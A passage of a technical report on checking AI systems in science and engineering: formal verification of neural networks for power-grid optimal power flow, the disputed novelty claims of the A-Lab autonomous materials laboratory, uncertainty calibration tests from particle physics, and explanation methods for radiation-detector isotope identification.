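A proof about a neural network needs a property and a region of inputs over which the property should hold. For a network that chooses generator settings, the property might be that no line exceeds its limit, and the region might be all inputs in which each load is between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For a network that labels the grid secure or insecure, the property might be that the label stays the same for small changes around a known state. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for every point in the region or find a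 counterexample.

Most of these networks are built from weighted sums and the function ReLU(z), which is the larger of z and 0. A tiny network with two such units is enough to show the methods:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The property that y never exceeds 1.5 is true, but not every method can prove it.

1. **Interval bounds.** The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is above the limit, the proof fails. The bound is loose because it combines the first unit's value at x = 2 with the second unit's value at x = 1 or below.
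2. **Linear bounds.** These keep track of x. The first unit equals x everywhere in the region. The second is never less than α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. So y is at most x − α(x − 1), which is highest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 2 again, but a slope of 1 gives 1 and proves the limit. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.
3. **Exact encoding.** A variable b records whether the second unit is off (0) or on (1). If s is the unit's output, four constraints describe it: s ≥ 0, s ≥ x − 1, s ≤ b and s ≤ x − b. With b = 0 they force s to be 0, and with b = 1 they force it to be x − 1. An optimizer then finds the largest possible x − s, which is exactly 1. Because b has to be a whole number, this is called a mixed-integer program.
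4. **Branching.** The verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately. For x from 0 to 1, even interval bounds give a maximum of 1. For x from 1 to 2 they still give 2, so the verifier splits again, and both halves now have a maximum of 1.5. Three parts are enough to prove the limit. Verifiers can also split on whether a particular unit is on or off.

The first two methods are fast, and any proof they find is valid, but they can fail to prove a true property. Exact encoding and branching settle every such question given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially because each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

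### The first worst-case guarantees

Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis, of the Technical University of Denmark, first applied such methods to networks that classify a grid as secure or insecure. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues then used exact encoding to find the largest violation a network could cause anywhere in its input region. They trained small networks, with three layers of 50 units, on DC optimal power flow for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum.

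The networks looked good in ordinary tests. On the 118-bus grid, the average error in a generator's output was 0.31 percent of its range. The worst cases were far larger:

| Grid | Total maximum load (MW) | Generator limit violation, test average (MW) | Worst in 100,000 samples (MW) | Computed worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
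| 118 buses | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst case was about 120 times the average and almost a quarter of the grid's total load. The gap between the samples and the computed worst case was even larger for lines, where the largest overload in the samples was 15.6 MW and the computed worst case was 511 MW. On the 57-bus grid, the method found that no demand in the region could overload a line.

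Random testing misses these cases because they lie at the edges of the region. Suppose a bad violation requires ten loads to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once. If the loads vary independently and uniformly, this happens in one sample in ten billion. Because the violations lie at the edges, one remedy is to train a network on a wider range of demand than it will meet in use. When Venzke and colleagues cut 8 percentage points from each end of the load range, the worst violations on three grids fell below 20 percent of their original size.

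The computation also returns the demand pattern that causes the worst violation, so engineers can see what went wrong. In 18 of 35 trained networks, the worst violation was at the generator that balances the grid, because it has to make up any difference between the network's predicted generation and the actual demand.

On a laptop, preparing the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average and solving the programs for violations took 1.4 minutes. Proving how much more the network's answer could cost than the best one was harder, because the program must also include the conditions for the best answer. This took about 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid and did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) later addressed the cost problem for DC grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit on each calculation.

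One shortcut weakens Venzke and colleagues' claim that their results are exact. To shrink the programs, they fixed every unit that had always been on, or always off, in the training and test data, which was more than half of the units. A unit that never switched in the data may still switch elsewhere in the region, so without a further check the computed worst case could miss an input where this happens.

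### Extending the proofs to AC power flow

The nonlinear equations of AC power flow make the mixed-integer program much harder to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt that failed to find the worst line violation on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

Researchers have since turned to linear bounds with branching. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses and compared two network designs. The "power" network predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the resulting voltages and flows. The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas give everything else. Verifiers cannot analyze the conventional program's repeated calculations, so they could bound line flows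 only for the voltage network.

Giraud and colleagues wanted to find the size of the largest violation, but a verifier returns only yes or no, so they ran it repeatedly with different values. If the verifier proves that a violation cannot exceed some value, that value becomes the new upper bound, and the next test uses a lower one. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the upper bound stays the same and the next test uses a higher value. They limited the search to 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

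They also added fast linear bounds to the training itself, so that the network learned to keep its worst-case ceiling low as well as its average error. For the voltage network on the 793-bus grid, the results were as follows, in "per unit" (for power, one unit is usually 100 MW in such test grids, and for voltage it is the nominal value):

| Limit | Worst in test set, ordinary training | Worst in test set, new training | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, new training |
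|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Reactive power sustains voltages but delivers no net energy. The ceiling of 3,820 units is about 29 times the whole grid's demand. No real violation could be that large, so the bounds were too loose to be useful. The true worst case lies between the largest violation in the test set and the ceiling.

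The improvement is difficult to interpret because the ceiling on active power violations fell by a factor of about 800, but the worst such violation in the test set hardly changed, and the worst voltage violation grew. Much of the gain may therefore come from networks being easier to verify rather than behaving better. A provable ceiling is still valuable to an operator who needs a guarantee, but 0.35 is far too high for voltage, which grids normally keep within about 10 percent of its nominal value. Giraud and colleagues agree that the ceiling may have to fall further before wide use.

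They write that they verified "all operational constraints", meaning that they computed an upper bound on each kind of violation. Only a few of these bounds were zero, such as the one for line flows on the 57-bus grid. The constraints they checked also exclude the balance between supply and demand at each bus. On the 793-bus grid with the new training, the voltages predicted by the network would supply individual loads with only 85 percent accuracy for active power and 72 percent for reactive power, compared with 90 and 82 percent under ordinary training. A guarantee about line flows is weaker if the flows correspond to loads somewhat different from those the grid must serve.

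### The 2026 competition of verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current verifiers on computers of equal cost. The competition included 13 tools and 3,618 problems from fields such as image recognition, aircraft control and power grids. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

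The grid problems cover AC optimal power flow, with networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. Each problem starts from a demand pattern with a known feasible solution, and the tool must determine whether small changes in demand could push a violation above a tolerance. The problems cover four types of violation, including power imbalance at each bus. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which Giraud and colleagues also used, solved 68 of the 69 problems, with an average time limit of ten minutes per problem. It proved that the violation stays within tolerance in 62 of them and found counterexamples in the other six. The tools that placed third and fourth overall solved 40 and 48 problems.

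This looks much better than the loose ceilings on the 793-bus grid, but the questions are easier. Each of the competition's regions surrounds a single demand pattern, while Giraud and colleagues covered the entire range from 60 to 100 percent. The competition's grid problems also use change sizes and tolerances chosen so that a simple search found no violation. The six counterexamples therefore show violations that a standard attack had missed.

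Some verifiers in the competition gave wrong answers. The winner gave one on the main set of problems, the fourth-place tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug. These counts may be too low, because when tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds the input that refutes it, except in problems with answers known in advance. The proof assistants that mathematicians use produce proofs that a separate program can check. The competition does not yet require this of its tools, but the organizers call it a longer-term goal.

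Checkable proofs would matter more now that AI systems write verifiers, because they would let an engineer rely on a verifier without having to trust its code. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up, over two months. None of Vibecheck's answers were judged wrong, and it came within 3 percent of the winner's score.

Rounding can also make a network break a limit it was proved to meet, if the proved result is close to that limit. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

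### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof holds for every input in its region, including the rarest, whereas a conformal interval guarantees coverage only on average. But the proof depends on the property, grid model and region that engineers specified.

The property being proved may be incomplete, as with the missing balance in the work on the 793-bus grid. It can also be correct for one version of the physics without covering another. A proof based on DC power flow cannot show that voltages are safe, because the approximation assumes that voltages don't change.

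The grid model may also be wrong. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed arrangement of lines, so if a storm takes out a line and the flows redistribute, their proof no longer applies. Engineers would need a separate proof for each arrangement, or a network that takes the state of the lines as an input, which makes the proof harder. Small errors in a model can have large effects. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with very low impedance, where a 1 percent error in predicted voltage becomes an error of about 50 units in current.

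Faulty measurements are harder to notice. A reading like the one from the frozen wind-farm meter would lie well inside any reasonable region. The proof would still hold, but the network's output would be based on grid conditions that differ from the real ones.

Inputs outside the region are easier to guard against, because software can compare each load with its permitted range and call a conventional solver if one falls outside. Few other AI models have such a clear boundary. But emergencies, when operators need the most help, are likely to fall outside the region, where the proof does not apply. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100 percent because the optimization often had no solution there, and operators would have to cut off some customers.

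A proof that an overload can never exceed 20 MW also does not show how likely an overload is. The worst case may require a pattern of demand that never occurs, such as very high demand in one town and very low demand in the next on the same evening. Giraud and colleagues trained on loads that tend to rise and fall together but computed ceilings that hold for every combination of loads, so unrealistic patterns may explain some of the gap between the test results and the ceilings. Engineers can reduce the gap by excluding such patterns from the region the proof covers, as long as they are sure that the patterns cannot happen.

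### Checking each answer with a solver

Operators can check each of the network's answers as it arrives instead of proving a property of all possible answers. The network proposes generator settings, a conventional power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and line flows, and software compares them with the limits. If the settings fail, the operator runs the full optimization. The check takes much less computation than the optimization because the generator settings are already fixed.

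The power network of Giraud and colleagues includes the power-flow calculation, and it was still 140 times faster than the full optimization on the 793-bus grid. The voltage network, which skips this calculation, was about 60,000 times faster. If the optimization takes 10 seconds, the power network needs about 0.07 seconds and the voltage network less than a thousandth of a second. This difference is irrelevant to an operator who updates generator settings every five minutes, so there is little reason to give up the power-flow check. If the check rejected 5 percent of answers and the full optimization were run for those, the average time would rise to 0.57 seconds, which is still about 17 times faster than optimizing every time.

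The check covers safety limits but not cost, so settings that pass can still be needlessly expensive. For linear problems, duality provides a quick test of cost. Any solution to a related "dual" problem gives a cost that no valid answer can beat. If the proposed settings cost $102,000 an hour and the dual solution gives $100,000, the settings are at most 2 percent above the best possible cost. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) applies this test to choosing generator outputs. It also lists designs that guarantee answers within the limits, so only the cost needs to be checked.

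Checking each answer is enough when there is time, when the check would reveal any serious fault, and when a conventional solver can take over before the decision is due. For most generator scheduling, checking is better than a proof because it uses the current arrangement of lines and works for any level of demand. It also rejects unsafe answers, whereas a proof would only have shown that they were possible. But like a proof, a check depends on the grid model and the measurements, so it would accept an answer based on the frozen meter.

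A proof is more useful when nobody can check each answer. An automatic controller may have to act within a fraction of a second, and a study of many possible failures may involve too many cases to check. At the speeds above, 43,000 cases would take about 51 minutes with the power-flow check and about 7 seconds without it.

### What operators use and what the rules require

Grid operators widely use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and solar power, but conventional optimization still decides how generators run. The national laboratories are developing tools more closely tied to operating decisions. *Advances In AI for Science*, a 2026 slide deck from the U.S. Department of Energy, describes LUMINA, a model that screens possible failures for violations of grid limits and for the risk that operators will have to cut off customers. The slides report that LUMINA screens about 43,000 scenarios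 in five minutes on one graphics processor, while a traditional solver screens about 30 in the same time. LUMINA then passes the riskiest cases to a detailed physics simulation.

These are the developers' own figures. According to the slides, LUMINA also covers 99 percent of the outage risk, compared with 0.5 percent for the solver. "Coverage" here means the probability of the scenarios examined and is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. It does not measure how often LUMINA judged those scenarios correctly. Both ran on one graphics processor, so the comparison also doesn't show how many scenarios an operator's existing computers could handle.

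The physics simulation catches false alarms because it examines every case on the shortlist. It cannot catch dangerous cases that LUMINA ranked as safe, because nobody simulates those cases. Engineers could estimate how often this happens by simulating a random sample of the rejected cases. If 300 sampled cases were all safe, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the rejected cases were dangerous, though 1 percent of 43,000 is still 430 cases. A verifier could help by proving that every scenario in a given region that breaks a limit is flagged, but the slides do not mention such a proof.

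GridMind, another tool in the slides, uses several AI agents to run grid analyses that operators request in ordinary language. Physics-based solvers do many of the calculations, which guards against numerical errors. But the solvers would not detect that an agent had chosen the wrong analysis or overlooked a line that was down for repair. Formal verification can do little about such mistakes, because nobody has a mathematical specification of the right analysis for a request in plain English.

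The rules for grid operators do not require proofs about neural networks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the US grid, which mostly concern what operators must achieve. For example, transmission operators must make sure someone assesses the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. They remain responsible for the result whichever software they use.

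In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. A solver check with a conventional fallback fits this advice well, and a proof would count as part of the testing.

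The European Union's AI Act goes further, treating AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity and requiring risk management, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Whether the duties cover a given grid tool will depend largely on what counts as a safety component. A network whose every proposal goes through a solver may fall outside the definition, but a screening tool that decides which failures engineers examine is more likely to qualify.

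## Checking discoveries claimed by an autonomous materials laboratory

To confirm that a material is new, chemists have to compare it with everything already on record. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere re-examined its data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The laboratory's software had attached confidence estimates to its identifications, but those estimates did not account for the most common mistake.

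### How the A-Lab identified its products

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders and decides for itself what to try next. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, describe a loop that amounts to six steps:

1. Software selects a target from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The target must be absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalog of known crystals. Calculations must also show that it is stable, or within 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom of being stable.
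2. A machine-learned model proposes up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials in the literature. A second model proposes a temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders, heat them and grind the product.
4. An instrument measures how the product scatters X-rays. Each crystal structure scatters them strongly at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks.
5. A neural network picks the compounds whose simulated patterns best match the measured one. A second program then performs a Rietveld refinement: it adjusts a model of those crystals until the calculated pattern fits the measurement, and estimates how much of each compound is present.
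6. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counts a success. Otherwise an algorithm uses what it has learned from the failed reactions to choose another recipe.

The A-Lab team reported that the lab made 41 of its 58 target compounds, or 71 percent. The lab tried 355 recipes, of which 37 percent produced their target. The team then reground and reheated some failed samples by hand, which raised the total to 43. As far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

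### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked all 43 products. They praised the robots and the recipe planning, but concluded that the A-Lab had misidentified most of its products and that the rest were already known. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, not the ordered compounds the A-Lab had predicted.

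In a disordered material such as mixed sodium and potassium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms share one set of positions at random, and crystallographers describe each position as, say, 70 percent sodium and 30 percent potassium. The quantum-mechanical calculations behind the Materials Project require one definite element at every position, so the database contains only ordered structures. A "theoretical" compound may therefore be an ordered version of a disordered material that chemists made long ago. The A-Lab's search for new targets would not reliably detect such cases, because many known disordered compounds are missing from the crystal catalog too.

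The stability calculations also favor ordered structures because they apply to absolute zero. At 900 °C, an ideal random mixture of two elements in equal parts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2, or about 70 meV for each shared position. If a quarter of the atoms occupy such positions, the reduction is about 18 meV per atom. To form in the furnace, an ordered structure needs an energy advantage larger than this reduction, and the A-Lab's 10 meV margin did not include this effect.

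X-ray diffraction can often distinguish the ordered and disordered versions. Ordering usually makes the crystal's repeating unit larger or less symmetrical, which adds peaks to the diffraction pattern or changes their heights. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so the method fails when the two elements have nearly equal numbers of electrons. For example, Mn²⁺ and Fe³⁺ both have 23, so X-rays can hardly show which ion occupies which site in NaMnFe(PO₄)₂, one of the A-Lab's targets.

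According to Leeman and colleagues, most of the misreadings happened in two ways. In some cases the refinement had changed the symmetry of the target without anyone noticing. Suppose, for example, that a predicted ordered cell has edges of 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5 angstroms, and the program adjusts all three to 8.4. The fit improves, but the adjusted cell may now be that of the known disordered material. In other cases a known compound, or more often a mixture of several, explained the pattern better than the target did. Some of the fits were also very poor.

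A good fit would not have been enough either, because different structures can give the same pattern. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a product is disordered. If the ordered and disordered versions fit the measurement equally well, the chance stays at two thirds, however good the fit. It would change only with a measurement that one version fits better than the other.

Leeman and colleagues therefore want chemists to try to refute a claim that a material is new. If someone mixes elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, they should first test whether XY, XZ, YZ, other known compounds, leftover starting powder or contamination could explain the diffraction pattern. When a more symmetrical structure fits about as well as a less symmetrical one, they should choose the more symmetrical one, since lower symmetry gives the fit more adjustable numbers. They should also measure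 which elements the product contains. This test works best on pure samples, because a mixture gives only an average composition, and it cannot show whether the atoms are ordered when the ordered and disordered versions have the same composition.

### The correction

The A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), writing that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, by which they meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They refined the diffraction patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed a further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake.

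The paper's title now promises "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones. The main changes in the corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), are:

| | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), plus 4 inconclusive |
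| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 of 58 | Same or closely related compositions known for many |

The two re-analyses reach different totals partly because they use different criteria. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if the product is either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. A known disordered compound therefore counts as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as evidence against a discovery. The A-Lab could have made all 36 compounds without any of them being new. The teams also seem to disagree about some of the remaining patterns. Szymanski and colleagues report that none of the 36 can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues explained some products as mixtures of known compounds. Reviewers assessed the new refinements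 by Szymanski and colleagues, which makes them more credible, but the team still chose the criterion and did the fitting.

After the correction, the A-Lab is still a working research laboratory that makes many of the compounds people ask for. This is useful, but it is a much smaller claim than discovering 41 materials. However, a summary line above the corrected text still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

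The same problem has appeared outside this laboratory. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in the small part they examined of GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) reports the same confusion of order and disorder in a compound that Microsoft's generative model MatterGen had proposed as new. Juelsholt writes in the subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

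### Where the checks failed

The neural network estimated its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods that nuclear engineers compared. It ran 100 times on each pattern, with half of its connections switched off in each run. Its confidence was the share of runs that predicted the most common result, so if 92 runs predicted the target compound, the confidence was 92 percent.

But all 100 runs selected from the same list of crystals. For each target, the team trained a network on simulated patterns of that target and of known crystals with the same elements, with 200 variations of each to imitate strain, impurities and other experimental faults. If the true product was a disordered compound missing from the list, the network could only return the nearest match, which might well be the ordered target. Nearly all the runs could then give the same wrong answer, just as the weather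 networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Hurricane Lee would stay weak.

The refinement was supposed to catch such errors. The team had used reinforcement learning to train a program to minimize the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. The paper's methods include no estimate of how likely this program is to accept the wrong structure. The refinement was not an independent check either, because it started from the compounds the network had chosen and used the same calculated structure for the target. Leeman and colleagues conclude that automated Rietveld refinement is not yet reliable. The A-Lab team later counted four of 40 cases in which the software's results went beyond what the data supported, even with disordered products allowed.

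The predictions included no probability of disorder. This omission is probably the most important, because it affected the choice of targets, the network's list and the refinement. An estimate such as "70 percent likely to be disordered at 900 °C" would have shown the team that it needed evidence of order before claiming a new compound.

A better explanation of the network's output would have helped only a little. A map of the peaks that decided an identification might have shown that the network relied on strong peaks common to the ordered and disordered versions of a compound and ignored the weak peaks that indicate order, which could have made an experienced crystallographer suspicious. But the network was choosing from an incomplete list, and even an accurate map would not have identified the missing compound. Leeman and colleagues found the errors by comparing the measured patterns with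 known materials, which required chemical knowledge and the data but no insight into the network.

### Errors that lose discoveries and errors that create them

The A-Lab used each identification both to decide whether to try another recipe and to support a claim of discovery. A general argument for treating such purposes differently comes from a series of ten review articles on machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology, which Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) introduce in *VERaiPHY*. The series, whose recommendations are not binding, grew out of a 2024 meeting of PHYSTAT, a forum where physicists and statisticians have discussed their methods since 2000.

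Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that how much verification a model needs depends on where it is used in the analysis. (They use "verification" for testing the statistical behavior of a trained model, which this report would mostly call validation.) An analysis collects data, condenses them into a few informative quantities, models what those quantities should look like under each theory, and compares the model with the data. A poor network usually makes the result weaker if it is used to condense the data, but can make the result wrong if it is used to model what each theory predicts.

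Suppose 100 events in a particle collider come from a new particle. A network selects promising events, but 400 ordinary "background" events also pass its selection. Chance makes the background vary by about √400, or 20 events. A network that keeps 80 percent of the new particle's events gives an excess of 80 events, or four standard deviations. A weaker one that keeps 60 percent, with the same background, gives an excess of 60 events, or three standard deviations. With the weaker network, the physicists need about 1.8 times as much data to reach four standard deviations, but they don't claim anything false.

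Suppose there is no new particle, and a second network estimates the background. It predicts 400 events when the true average is 480. The experiment will typically record about 480, which looks like an excess of four standard deviations. With four times as much data, the experiment records about 1,920 events against a prediction of 1,600, and the apparent excess grows to eight standard deviations, above the five at which particle physicists normally announce a discovery. Although more data makes up for a weak selection, it makes a false discovery caused by a biased background estimate look more certain.

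A realistic uncertainty estimate would prevent the mistake. If the physicists know that the prediction of 400 could easily be off by 80, the combined uncertainty is √(20² + 80²), or about 82 events, and the excess of 80 is unremarkable. Grosso and colleagues therefore require an estimate of epistemic uncertainty wherever a learned model helps to build the statistical model or replaces a physics simulation, but not where a network only selects events. In either case, physicists must carry random measurement errors through every stage.

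Physicists can tolerate selection networks only if they know what share of events the network keeps, and if that share is the same in real data as in the simulation. If they believe the share is 80 percent when it is 60, they will underestimate the particle's production rate by a quarter. The real and simulated shares can differ when a network's performance depends on how many collisions overlap in the detector and the simulation gets that number wrong. A network can also learn to recognize flaws in the simulation instead of the particle, in which case it will do well in every simulated test but fail on real data.

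Some other errors can be corrected at a later step. For example, a network that imitates a detector may get the rarest energies wrong, and physicists can adjust its output to match real measurements from a region where they expect nothing new. They must use data the network wasn't trained on and include any remaining error in the final uncertainty. The correction can still miss errors in rare cases that those measurements don't cover.

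Frequent errors are also acceptable in networks that search for anything unusual, as long as someone tests their suggestions on fresh data. If a network scans 100 independent regions where nothing is happening, the chance that at least one shows a one-in-100 fluctuation is 63 percent. Testing that region again on the same data would only show the same fluctuation again.

By this reasoning, the A-Lab's identifications needed little verification when they were used to choose the next recipe. Wrongly marking a compound as missing wastes some furnace time. The corrected paper defends this use of the software on the grounds that it usually identifies the main compound in a sample. A false success is harder to correct, even in this role, because it ends the search and no later experiment reveals it. When the same identifications were used as evidence of new materials, no later step in the loop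 compared them with the known alternatives, and the correction had to come from outside.

Grosso and colleagues also judge the need for interpretability by what a system is used for. They consider it essential when a system steers experiments, as the A-Lab does, because scientists must be able to see whether it is pursuing their goal or exploiting a fault. Explanations of particular outputs are essential when a network reports an anomaly, since physicists must determine whether the cause is new physics or a faulty detector. Once physicists have thoroughly tested a network that sorts events, they don't need to understand its individual decisions. The review supports this rule with arguments and examples but does not measure how many false discoveries the rule would have prevented.

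### Testing a stated uncertainty

If an analysis depends on a network's uncertainty estimate, someone has to test that estimate. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide epistemic uncertainty into four parts: randomness in the training, limited data, a model that cannot represent the truth, and use outside the conditions of the training data. Repeated runs of one network, as in the A-Lab, mainly show how much its answers vary. A compound missing from the network's labels belongs to the third part, because the network cannot identify it even when all the runs agree.

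For a network that names compounds, one useful diagnostic is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into M groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a network identifies 100 samples. Its confidence averages 95 percent on 60 of them, but only 48 of those answers (80 percent) are correct. On the other 40, its confidence averages 70 percent and 28 answers (70 percent) are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends on how the testers group the answers, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a group can cancel.

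For a network that estimates a quantity, testers can measure the coverage of its intervals. They can also calculate the "pull" of each estimate, which is its error divided by its stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right and the errors follow a bell curve, the pulls average zero and have a standard deviation of one.

The two tests detect different faults. Suppose a network's energy estimates are 2 units too high on average, with a random scatter of 4 units, and its reported uncertainty is 4.5. Its intervals of ± 4.5 contain the true energy 68 percent of the time, as they should, so the network passes the coverage test. But the pulls average 0.44 instead of zero, and about five times as many misses are overestimates as underestimates. If physicists averaged thousands of these estimates, the random scatter would nearly vanish, but the error of 2 units would remain.

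An experiment often produces only one data set, so particle physicists run "multiclosure" tests on artificial ones. They choose a known law, simulate many data sets from it with realistic noise, and run the whole analysis on each. They then square the errors, divide by the estimated variance, and average the results, adjusting for correlated errors. A result near 1 means the stated uncertainties are about right. If the real errors are typically twice as large as stated, the result is about 4. Haußmann and colleagues also recommend proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which reflect both bias and poor calibration in a single score.

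All of these tests need cases where the correct answer is known. Simulations supply such cases easily, but a test that uses them cannot reveal a fault in the simulation, and a real discovery is by definition a case that nobody has seen before. The A-Lab has an advantage because chemists can make real test samples. They could prepare known compounds, some ordered and some disordered, remove several from the network's list, and count how often the software reports a new material. This would directly measure the rate of false discoveries, at least for compounds similar to those in the test.

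The need for such tests grows as AI agents take over whole analyses. Grosso and colleagues recommend that agents develop an analysis only on simulated data and use the real data once, at the end, so that the agents cannot tune the method to a chance fluctuation. They also point out that physicists have no equivalent of the proof checkers that mathematicians can use on AI-written proofs.

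## Explaining the alarms of radiation detectors

Border officers and search teams use radiation detectors to find smuggled or lost radioactive material, and somebody has to decide whether each alarm matters. A neural network can identify the source behind an alarm, and an explanation can show which part of the measurement led to that identification. Physics provides a way to check these explanations, which most other uses of AI lack. For example, cesium-137 emits gamma rays at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV), so a network that reports cesium should rely on counts near that energy.

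Most of this work is still research. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen write in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) that gamma-ray specialists have been slow to adopt large neural networks, probably because they have few labeled measurements for training. The three authors work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which helps US customs run its detectors.

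### What the network reads

A detector measures how much energy each gamma ray leaves in it, and a spectrum shows how many rays left each amount. Rays that leave all their energy form a peak, or line, at an energy characteristic of the isotope, while those that leave only part of it form a broad slope below the line. Soil, concrete and cosmic rays add a background everywhere. A detector driven past a source may collect only a few seconds of useful counts, and the line may barely rise above the background.

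Many alarms come from real but harmless radiation, for example from ceramic tiles, fertilizer or a recently treated hospital patient. A US customs officer has to resolve each of these "nuisance alarms", which takes work and delays trucks, according to PNNL (2016). Knowing the isotope helps the officer, because a load of fertilizer should contain potassium-40 but not cesium-137.

### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

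A gradient map, also called a saliency map, shows how much the network's score for an isotope would change if the count at one energy changed slightly. A variant called Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of an inner layer of the network.

Occlusion hides one region of the spectrum at a time and records how far the score falls.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, hide the regions in many combinations. The value of region i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed:

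φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of regions, S is any set of regions that excludes i, and f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible.

Cobalt-60, which has two lines, shows how the methods differ. Suppose the network gives cobalt a score of 5 percent when both lines are hidden, 90 percent when either one is visible and 95 percent when both are. Under occlusion, hiding either line lowers the score by only 5 points, so neither looks important. With Shapley values, a line adds 85 points when it is revealed first and 5 when it is revealed second, an average of 45, so the two lines together account for the full rise from 5 to 95. A gradient map could miss both lines, because a small change in either one hardly affects a score that is already near its maximum.

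64 regions have about 18 billion billion combinations, so SHAP, the usual software, tries a random sample of them. LIME, an older related method, masks spectra at random and fits a simple linear model to their scores. Language models can also give reasons in words, but this raises different problems.

### Four methods on one network

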